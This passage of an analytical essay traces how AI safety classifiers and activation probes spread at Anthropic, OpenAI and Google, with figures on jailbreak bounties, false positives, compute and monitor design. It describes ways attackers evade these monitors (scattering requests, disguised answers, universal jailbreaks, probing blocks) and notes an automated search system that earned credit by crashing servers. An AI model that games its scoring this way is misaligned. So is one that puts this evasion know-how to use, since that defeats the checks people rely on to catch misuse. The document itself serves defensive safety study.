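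In the same sample, most of the prototype's gain came from the input classifier, which checks the request. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 14% with neither classifier to 2% with only the input classifier and 0.5% with both.

### One week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a Claude model protected by the new classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 passed at least one level. Anthropic based its main figures on those 339, who together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

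Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The demonstration favoured attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by experiment. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Still, one week and a top prize of $20,000 are modest compared with the time and money a determined group could invest. The result suggests that the classifiers made universal jailbreaks slow to find, which is useful only if the company notices and fixes them in time.

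### Claude Opus 4 and the limits of its classifiers

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards in its safety policy. The company had not established that the model needed them but applied them as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifier system, which adds a middle category to the constitution for weapons-related uses that might be legitimate. If someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic plans to generate many variants of it and retrain the classifier on them within days or weeks.

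The scope was narrow. A footnote in that report says that the real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, although the launch announcement describes them as covering CBRN material in general. According to Anthropic, the safeguards did not aim to stop:

- misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons
- jailbreaks that work on only some questions
- requests for single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent

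The company reasoned that making these weapons takes a long time and many steps, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. Blocking a single textbook fact would annoy students without hindering that attacker much.

The 111 days therefore measure the time from a paper to a default safeguard on one model and, initially, against one kind of weapon. They also exclude earlier work, since Anthropic had recruited testers for a bounty programme in 2024, before the paper appeared. It ran another before launch, with the ASL-3 classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7.

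Anthropic reported that false positives had fallen significantly since the research phase and that the added compute was moderate, but gave no numbers for either. The 0.38-point and 23.7% figures come from a research system that covered a different weapon, so they are poor evidence of what users of Claude Opus 4 experienced.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

Eight weeks after the Opus 4 launch, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It was the first release OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Its system card describes a two-tier cascade like GPT-5.6's, with a fast topic check followed by a slower reasoning model, but the topic check covered only biology. The reasoning model classified whether content belonged to one of three categories (weaponisation, high-risk dual-use biology, or low-risk dual-use biology), which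 determined whether the user could see the answer. The monitor ran on all of the agent's traffic, checking users' messages, tool calls and final answers.

OpenAI published test results for each tier:

| Tier | Test material | Catch rate | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Content resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

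A wrong flag from the topic classifier only sends a harmless exchange to the second tier, but a wrong flag from the reasoning monitor can block an answer. About a third of the monitor's flags in this test were wrong, and OpenAI said it had accepted blocking some safe uses to catch more of the dangerous ones. But the test consisted of borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so neither rate is a good guide to performance on ordinary biology questions.

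Three weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and put the same monitor on all traffic to its two main reasoning versions, including traffic from outside developers. OpenAI ran no further tests on the monitor because it was reusing the same monitor models. It could extend the monitor to a second product so quickly because the monitor was separate from the model it watched. However, the old test results apply only if GPT-5's answers are similar enough to the agent's.

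OpenAI seems more likely to have developed its safeguards in parallel than to have adopted Anthropic's method. According to the system card, the safeguards came from more than a year of work on biological and chemical risk, which would have started before Sharma and colleagues' paper. Anthropic's published success may still have encouraged OpenAI to finish.

### Reading the request and the answer together

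Anthropic kept testing the 2025 design, and Cunningham and colleagues report two weaknesses in it. Attackers could scatter a harmful request so that no single piece looked suspicious, or get the protected model to disguise its answer. Both tactics tended to make the model worse at its task. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The researchers remained concerned because the gap between those two scores suggested that attackers might find a disguise that reduced performance even less.

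The researchers then developed the exchange classifier, which took little new work. They let an ordinary input classifier keep reading past the request as the answer arrived, with no special training. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now read the answers instead of a smaller one.

Testers tried to get each system to answer eight CBRN questions. A single attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by more than half. But at the old rate, they would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference.

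### What a cascade saves

Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier in front to bring compute use back down. It selects which exchanges go to the better classifier.

The saving is easy to work out. Let the second classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The smaller one costs about a third as much, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange is then

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

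The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, the share the paper reports. Reducing escalations further would therefore have saved little, since the total would still have been 0.33 with no escalations at all.

An activation probe nearly removes that fixed cost, because it reads internal states that the protected model has to compute anyway. In the final system a probe screens everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which gives

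0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.

Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives about 7.9, in line with the paper's reported eightfold reduction.

### Inside the probe

At each token, a language model produces a long list of numbers at each of its layers. These are its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b).

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t from all layers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The input to σ is called a logit. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

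A detector this simple can react to a single odd word, so the researchers smoothed its output. During training they averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so the probe had to detect signs of harm across the whole window to give a high score. In use, they replaced the window with a running average that favours recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

They also changed the loss. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, which causes trouble when two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe to score that shared paragraph at 0.5, since half of the exchanges containing it have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a weight of

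w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_k), summed over all tokens k,

where z_t is the smoothed logit. Tokens with low harm scores then hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and costs a lot. That suits a system in which one alarm can end the answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose prompts they had not used for training. It missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly as few as the larger. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it would have been a poor choice for deciding refusals on its own.

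Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores agreed less than those of the two text classifiers, presumably because activations contain information that the text does not. The final system scores an escalated exchange by weighting the probe's logit at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

### Comparing Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare the results as follows, with the compute cost of the 2025 design set at 100:

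| System | Compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

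The fall in compute is large and hard to dispute, but the evidence on robustness is much weaker. If testers had found vulnerabilities in the final system at the same rate as in the cascade, they would have found one or two, and they found one. Anthropic also changed the conditions between tests by raising the top reward, replacing four of the eight questions and using different protected models. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

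The refusal figures need care too. The first row describes Anthropic's reimplementation of the 2025 design, yet its 0.073% is about a fifth of the 0.38 points in the original paper. Several differences in measurement could explain this:

- The 2025 figure counts conversations and the 2026 figures count queries. A conversation usually contains several queries, so the same classifier would tend to look better by the newer measure.
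- The 2025 thresholds allowed up to half a percentage point of extra refusals on WildChat's multi-turn conversations, whereas in 2026 the researchers set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.
- The constitutions and the protected models were different.

Anthropic's public summary says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, where the measures match more closely, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system also refused more often than the two before it. Its main achievement was to screen with little compute while keeping refusals rare.

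The last row also differs from live use because its 0.050% comes from the month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the system blocked nothing. The figure is the share of queries that the system would have refused. The live figure could be higher or lower, since people whose requests are blocked often rephrase them and try again. Anthropic's summary calls the month a "deployment", which readers could easily take to mean that the system was already blocking answers.

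The summary also estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is consistent with the earlier figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. However, the trial used a different model, and the same classifier would make up a larger share of the total for a model that needs less compute.

### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind built its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's side of the conversation. Kramár and colleagues report that the main problem with standard designs was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

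The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. If someone hides one harmful request in a large amount of ordinary code, the low scores of the harmless tokens outweigh the high scores of the request. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

The researchers' remedy, MultiMax, replaces averaging with a maximum. It has several scoring heads, each of which looks for its own pattern, and it adds up the highest score that each head finds anywhere in the prompt:

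f = Σ max (v_h · y_j), with the maximum taken over all tokens j and the sum over all heads h.

Here y_j is a processed version of the activations at token j and v_h is the list of weights for head h. Harmless text can no longer dilute a harmful passage. But a long prompt gives each head a million chances to produce a high score by accident, so false positives go up. The researchers eventually chose a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of those averages.

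| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts worked at least as well as the selected probe but took 22 times as much computation. A better design achieved nearly the same result when trained only on short examples. Google also tried AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it had on its own produced designs resembling MultiMax, and the best performed about as well as the researchers' own.

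Google's system, like the companies' other systems, can pass difficult cases to a language model, but it uses two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and send only the cases in between to the language model. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report a combination that outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

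In testing, the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Flash alone missed 14% and 21%, respectively. A company that relied only on the probe would save a lot of money but catch noticeably fewer attacks.

Anthropic's published probe design gave Google a useful starting point, but Google had to do substantial work of its own before it could put a probe into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested several designs, including a probe with a running average that Anthropic researchers had proposed in 2025. That probe caught 98% of attacks in long prompts but flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

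### Predicting how good a probe will be

A probe reads one particular model's activations, so a company has to train a new probe for each new model, which it doesn't have to do with a separate text classifier. Until recently, the company could find out how well the new probe would work only by building it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, October 2026) showed that much of a probe's performance can be predicted in advance. Wei had led Anthropic's work on exchange classifiers and cascades.

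Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 openly available models from five families. The six data sets covered jailbreaks, prompt injection, general harm, violations of a written policy, false statements, and sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. Each contained up to a million labelled examples in matched pairs that differed only in the part that decided the label. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses.

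With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the size of the model:

E(N) = A · N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions and A and α are constants for each family and task. For the Qwen2.5 models on the task of spotting false statements, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size cut the floor by about 14%. With fewer labels, the error is higher:

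E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

D is the number of labels, and B was 3,400 in this case. For a model with 16 billion parameters, the floor is about 0.08. The formula predicts that a probe on that model gets halfway from guessing to the floor with 850 labels, and nine tenths of the way with 7,650. Larger models have a lower floor and need fewer labels to cover a given fraction of the distance to it.

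Wu and Wei fitted these formulas to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the next larger model's error. The predictions were within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. The formulas also helped to choose between designs. For one 32-billion-parameter model, they predicted that Anthropic's all-layer probe would overtake a simpler one at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

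This could make probes easier to carry over to each new model, because a safety team could decide how many labels to collect before the model is ready. But the team couldn't use it to predict how many users a probe will inconvenience. Wu and Wei's measure averages performance over every possible threshold, while a deployed probe works at one threshold, usually one where false positives are very rare. Two probes with the same average error can perform very differently at that threshold, so a company would still have to test the finished probe on its own traffic.

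## The view that the design made it spread

The simplest explanation for why safety classifiers spread so quickly is that they were easy to add to a product. This explanation rests on three claims. A company can change a classifier without touching the protected model (separability). An engineering team can judge from a few numbers whether the classifier is good enough to ship (measurability). The misuse that companies fear most leaves recognisable traces in text, usually many (fit with misuse). If all three are true, companies needed little outside pressure to adopt classifiers.

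### Changing the classifier without changing the model

To change what a model refuses, a company has to retrain it and check that its other abilities haven't suffered. Before turning to classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried training a model on successful attacks, but this did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as when the conversation moved from ordinary text to code. A classifier required no change to the model's training, and the team could adapt it quickly when they noticed a weakness, without collecting new data by hand.

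OpenAI has gone further and taken the rules out of the classifier's training. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal OpenAI tool, Safety Reasoner, that takes a written policy as input each time it classifies content. OpenAI can therefore change the rules on a live product faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate.

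For outside developers, the clearest example of interchangeable parts is any-guardrail, a free tool from Mozilla.ai, an AI company started by Mozilla. According to Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail*, guard models were tedious to compare because each had its own way of preparing text and reporting a verdict. The tool gives them all one interface. A developer names a guard model, sends it text and gets back a verdict on whether the text is acceptable. Trying another model mostly means changing the name. Mozilla.ai's reference page *Types* describes a single result format for every guard model, so the rest of the application can stay as it is.

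Classifiers are not always interchangeable in practice. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, its tool returns a verdict and a list of violated categories for Llama Guard 3 but no score, so a developer who had set a threshold on another classifier's scores could not carry it over. The tool does not support Llama Guard 4, partly because that model also handles images and the interface accepts only text. Companies also complain to Mozilla.ai that guard models work badly in their setting, either because the list of harms is wrong for them or because their users' text differs from the training data, and a common format fixes neither problem. Because the tool has so far focused on experimentation, it is better evidence that developers can compare classifiers easily than that they swap them in live products.

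### The better classifiers are less separate

The most capable designs depend more on the system around them. An exchange classifier needs the whole conversation, and an activation probe needs the protected model's internal states.

This is a small concession for exchange classifiers, because they still read only text, and text looks much the same whichever model wrote it. Cunningham and colleagues compared an exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 with an older pair of classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, and judged that the difference between the guarded models did not matter much.

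Probes, by contrast, can get worse at detecting harm when the model they monitor changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and then altered the models in twelve ways. Duan scored each probe on how well it ranked harmful examples above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Storing a model's numbers at lower precision, a common way to save money, lowered the score by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Duan also found a repair that maps the altered model's internal states back towards the old ones without any new labels. It worked in all 111 cases that needed it, though recovering half of the loss was enough to count as success.

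A probe can also become unusable while keeping its ranking ability. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then changed only the underlying model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a service with 10 million harmless exchanges a day, that would be a rise from about 100,000 flags to 1.5 million. None of the 18 comparisons would have triggered an alarm under Duan's criteria, because the ranking barely changed. The scores of harmless prompts shifted, and many now fell above the old threshold.

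After updating its model, the company can correct the probe's threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model, which needs no new labels. Duan's kind of repair was less reliable for this purpose, and one version left the false positive rate well off target in every case Shire and Kim tried. Their study assumes a company that updates its model and forgets about the probe. A careful company wouldn't do that, but it would have to remember the probe at every update.

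Defenders of the design view can reply that even a probe leaves the protected model's weights untouched. That's true, and it covers what probably worries a product team most. If a new probe starts blocking half the customers, the team can switch it off and the model is unchanged. But the reply doesn't cover changes to the model, which a company can't safely make without checking the probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes reducing this dependence by describing each internal state through its relation to a set of reference examples, instead of by its raw numbers. According to Shire and Kim, such probes lose less of their ranking ability after an update. Whether they also keep their false positive rate is a separate question, for the reason given above.

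A more fundamental objection comes from theory. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that run much faster than the model they guard, as a low-compute commercial classifier would. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no such filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open, so the model has time to open them but the filter doesn't. A second result shows that when the harm in an answer is hard to judge, an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model.

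Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proof behave in contrived ways, but note that contrived attacks in cryptography have later turned into real ones. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that works for every model. No company waited for such a guarantee before shipping a classifier, so the theorem doesn't undermine the design view as an account of adoption. It applies to filters that can't see inside the model, which suggests that classifiers are moving toward using the model's internals. Cunningham and colleagues propose going further, by feeding the classifier's signals into the way the protected model generates text, or by training that model to resist requests to disguise its answers. The second option would give up separability altogether.

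Separability is a good explanation of how classifiers first got into products, but a weaker one of what happened next. Llama Guard and the monitor that OpenAI reused for GPT-5 classify text. Probes, which came later, depend more on the model they monitor, and companies accepted that because probes took so little compute to run.

### Numbers a team can work towards

Sharma and colleagues started from requirements that an engineer could check. The system had to respond without much delay, show users the answer as it was generated, and rarely interfere with legitimate use. They set numerical limits for the last requirement. Besides the half-point limit on multi-turn conversations, they allowed false positives on at most 5% of single-turn WildChat requests and a rise of at most five percentage points on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals.

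Testing by human attackers also measures robustness in hours of work, a unit that managers can understand. Testers of Anthropic's older pair of classifiers found four attacks that drew reasonably detailed answers to all eight target questions, and they estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each. Testers found one such attack against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. These figures are easier to act on than a general statement that a model is fairly robust, but they are noisy, since the second rests on a single success.

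Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored each probe with a single number, which gave a weight of 50 to errors on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to errors on harmless questions about security. This let them hand much of the search for better designs to AlphaEvolve, which closed about half of the gap between a standard probe and the best possible performance. They think automated search suits safety problems that can be expressed as a number or a small set of numbers. Some apparent gains, however, came from lucky random starts, and in a related experiment on generating test attacks, the program earned credit by crashing the servers until the researchers changed the scoring.

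Outsiders can compare classifiers too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a comparison of guard models by catch rate, over-refusal and delay. It produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes guard models.

A guard model's score depends heavily on the test. Mozilla.ai found that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless prompts in one public test of over-refusal and 12.6% in another. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark built from the safety policies of many fields, found that guard models' performance varied widely between kinds of risk and that most remained vulnerable to attack. It also found that they tended to miss harmful content rather than wrongly flag harmless content. A plausible reason is that customers complain about false positives, while missed attacks usually go unnoticed.

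A team can therefore tell when users will tolerate a classifier, but it is much harder to tell when the classifier is strong enough. Sharma and colleagues expected further testing to reveal new weaknesses. A team can still use the numbers to decide when it can reasonably ship, and that may be enough for this view to explain adoption.

Measurability doesn't set classifiers apart from trained refusals, though, because developers can run the same attacks and harmless prompts against a model without a classifier. It better explains why classifiers reached products sooner than, for example, methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers, where it's hard to agree on what a correct label would be.

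### Why misuse suits a classifier

A classifier can stop only what it can recognise. Requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the answers to them, are reasonably distinctive. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need many such answers, because an AI model gives serious help only if its information is reliable, detailed and available for the great majority of the steps. They therefore focused on stopping universal jailbreaks and could tolerate an occasional leaked answer.

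Cyberattacks fit less well. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests in this area closely resemble useful defensive work and are not so different from ordinary programming. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a famous data breach. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively. A security professional would encounter these mistakes far more often than the average user.

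### The argument about imperfect models

Before any large developer had used safety classifiers to guard a model it considered dangerous, AI safety researchers argued about whether such classifiers could work. In 2023, advocates of research on adversarial robustness (making models behave correctly under deliberate attack) warned that AI might soon help amateurs build biological weapons, and that jailbreaks still worked on the best models. After a decade of work on simpler systems, the most robust models still failed on about three in ten inputs in a basic image-sorting test, even against a restricted attacker. The advocates thought a monitoring model would not solve the problem, because an attacker could fool the monitor as well.

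Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in January 2024 that a company serving a model over an API, where requests run on the company's own machines, has options besides making the model unbreakable. It could remove most biology from the main model's training data and offer a second model that includes the biology to people who need it. Several monitoring models would score each request to the second model, people would review the most suspicious ones, and the company would ban offenders and report them to the police. An attacker would have to get past the model and all the monitors repeatedly, without a chance to practise. Greenblatt thought this could work with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2, and proposed testing it by having a team of biologists and AI experts attempt around 50 dangerous queries.

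Greenblatt's plan for cybercrime was less strict. Criminals can already hire hackers, so the main danger is that AI makes hacking much cheaper, and that takes an enormous number of requests. Damage might stay below $100 million even if as many as 100,000 harmful queries got through.

The robustness advocates accepted much of this but pointed to the cost of weak monitors. Suppose a subscriber paying $20 a month sends 300 queries, and a human reviewer spends 15 seconds on each. The review would take an hour and a quarter and cost $6.25 at $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15. A dependable classifier that cleared 99% of the queries would cut that cost by 99%, so robustness research would still be useful for making the plan affordable. The advocates also noted that nobody had publicly built or tested the full set of defences.

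Another critic asked what would happen once models surpassed human experts, when a few answers might be enough. Greenblatt agreed that this would be a problem, but thought it might arise only after AI had already transformed the world. He thought specialised biology tools might be an exception, but a company could have a person check every request to those.

Greenblatt thought preventing AI takeover was a better use of most safety researchers' time than preventing misuse, partly because safeguards against misuse looked fairly achievable. Greenblatt also noted that serious misuse would threaten AI companies' commercial success, which gives them a reason to invest in preventing it. This supports the design view, since a method can spread quickly because it is tractable and useful to the company, however important the risk it addresses. It also weakens the case for treating fast adoption as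 a sign that companies are good at acting on safety research in general.

The first Claude model guarded by classifiers launched about 16 months later. Sharma and colleagues thank Greenblatt, among others, for feedback on their paper, so they probably knew the argument, but the acknowledgement doesn't show that the argument shaped the design.

### One hundred chances to catch someone

The numerical core of Greenblatt's case is short. Suppose the company can afford to have people review the most suspicious 0.1% of biology queries, and that a skilled attacker's query lands in that group only 5% of the time. That sounds like a poor monitor. But if the attacker's plan needs n queries and each has an independent probability q of a flag, then

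chance of no flag = (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Queries the plan needs | Chance of no flag at 5% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

If the attacker made 100 queries, the company would catch them about 99.4% of the time, assuming that the reviewer recognises the query and that a ban or an arrest follows in time.

It also applies to only one attacker. If 200 people tried independently, the chance that at least one finished without being flagged would be about 70%. Greenblatt anticipated this and suggested that a company with more than three open police investigations should either shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

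The formula's weak point is its assumption that each query's chance of being flagged is independent of the others. Escaping 99 times is strong evidence that an attacker has found something the monitor can't detect, yet the formula makes the hundredth query as likely to be flagged as the first. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the monitor flags every query from 5% of attackers and none from the other 95%. The average query still has a 5% chance of being flagged, but an attacker now has a 95% chance of finishing unflagged.

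A milder version does plenty of damage too. Let one attacker in ten have a method that always works, and let the monitor flag the others' queries at 5.56% each, which keeps the average at 5%. The chance of finishing unflagged is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.0556)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.103,

or about 10%, some 17 times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the one attacker in ten. In general, if the flag rate differs from one attacker to another, the chance of escape is higher than the formula gives for the average rate, because the attackers with low rates account for most of the escapes.

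The formula is therefore least reliable against a universal jailbreak, the case that matters most. Combining monitors helps only if they tend to miss different things, as a probe and a text classifier do. Greenblatt's plan also relied on secrecy, in that attackers weren't supposed to learn that they had failed until they were banned. When a classifier blocks an answer in real time, the attacker learns this at once, and someone who can keep opening new accounts can use the blocks to search for a method that works. Companies that block answers have to rely on account reviews and bans to limit that search.

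The calculation is still a good reason to think a mediocre monitor can be worth having, but it doesn't show that any deployed classifier provides 99.4% protection.

### What the view predicts

If the design of add-on safeguards explains how quickly they spread, they should reach products sooner than equally useful methods that alter the protected model. OpenAI is a counterexample. By October 2025 it was training its main reasoning models to learn and reason about its safety policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. This method changes the protected model, yet OpenAI adopted it alongside its classifiers. For a company that is always training new models, one more change to the training may not be much extra work. But this is only one case, and a fairer test would compare how long many methods of both kinds took to be adopted.

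If the design made classifiers spread, they should also have arrived first where harm is easiest to recognise. That fits reasonably well, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's strictest classifiers began with biology, and the difficult cybersecurity cases came later. But companies' safety policies also stressed biological weapons most, so this pattern doesn't show whether the design or outside pressure was responsible.

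Small companies are a cleaner test of this view, because many of them have no safety policy to satisfy and no model that anyone considers dangerous. If ease of use is enough to make guard models spread, many small companies should be running them by default. The public usage figures are too poor to show whether they are.

Timing is the weakest point of the design view. OpenAI's moderation service in 2022 and Llama Guard in 2023 were already separable and measurable, yet in early 2025 Anthropic still usually deployed Claude with trained refusals alone. A defender can say that earlier classifiers weren't accurate enough for weapons-related content, and the prototype that refused 44% of traffic supports that. If so, the decisive change was a fall in false positives, and adoption should have followed improvements in the classifiers more closely than the release of more dangerous models. It would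 be strong evidence for the design view if a company switched on a strict weapons classifier, with no law or policy requiring it, for a model it was confident posed no weapons risk. Claude Opus 4 comes close, because Anthropic had not established that the model needed the safeguards, but it hadn't ruled that out either.

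## The view that policies, law and product launches made it spread

The best evidence for this view is the timing, which is also a problem for its rival, the design view. The strict classifiers for weapons arrived between April and August 2025. In those months OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models that they thought might be close to giving real help with biological or chemical weapons, and all three had promised strong safeguards for such models. On this view, the companies added safeguards when they did because of those promises and launches, and they used classifiers because no other safeguard was ready.

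### How a promise becomes a deadline

In these promises, a company names a capability threshold, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies that had published policies of this general kind by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, nine set capability thresholds, and nine say when they would hold back a release.

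A company's safeguards team normally competes with every other team for staff and computing power. But if a promise like this means the next flagship model can't launch until the safeguards work, the product and sales teams need them too.

Few of the policies commit specifically to classifiers. In the passages that METR quotes, the coding company Magic says it may use output classifiers, and Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, says it already uses safety classifiers. Amazon describes systems that moderate inputs and outputs as the model runs. Most of the others promise a result, such as resisting persistent misuse, without specifying a method. So the policies mostly created demand for robustness, which doesn't by itself explain why companies met that demand with classifiers.

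### Anthropic, from the 2023 policy to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic is the best-documented example. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, when its best model was Claude 2. Anthropic said that any future model that reached ASL-3 should have "classifiers or similar technologies" to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, in addition to trained refusals. It also promised not to release such a model if world-class experts could get dangerously useful help from it after dozens of hours of trying. Anthropic expected these constraints to matter within a year or two, and Claude Opus 4 launched under them 20 months after the policy took effect.

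Anthropic seems to have made its policy commitments before it knew how to meet them. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that universal jailbreaks were easy to find and use in 2023, and that the company had committed itself to solving a hard technical problem. Sharma and colleagues published their solution in January 2025 and stated in a footnote that they had done the work as part of the policy's commitments. They wrote this almost four months before any Claude model launched with the classifiers, so they weren't attributing the work to the policy only after the launch.

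The policy also determined what happened when Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained at the launch that a model needs the stricter safeguards if it reaches a threshold or if the company hasn't established that it is far enough below one. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but warned that the next one might. It called the decision on Opus 4 a precaution, which is fair, but under its own rule doubt alone could require the safeguards.

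When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy that February, it wrote that it had developed input and output classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. It had hoped the policy would act as a "forcing function" by making important safeguards a requirement for launching new models. Its safety roadmap says the policy did this for the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its own policy worked, but the 2023 text and the 2025 footnote support the claim, and both predate the success Anthropic describes.

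The policy in force at the launch complicates this causal account. Version 2.2 had taken effect eight days earlier, on 14 May 2025. Its deployment standard, which Anthropic reproduces in an appendix, has seven criteria, and none mentions classifiers. One criterion is several layers of defence, with a high catch rate from trained refusals given as an example. Anthropic could have complied on paper without a classifier, but refusals alone had failed against most of the jailbreaks that Sharma and colleagues collected, so the company had few other options.

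If Anthropic could not meet the standard in time, the policy let it use a stopgap, which could be blocking some answers, handing a risky subject to a less capable model, or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. Each of these still requires a way to recognise the subject, so the launch would probably have included some sort of classifier anyway.

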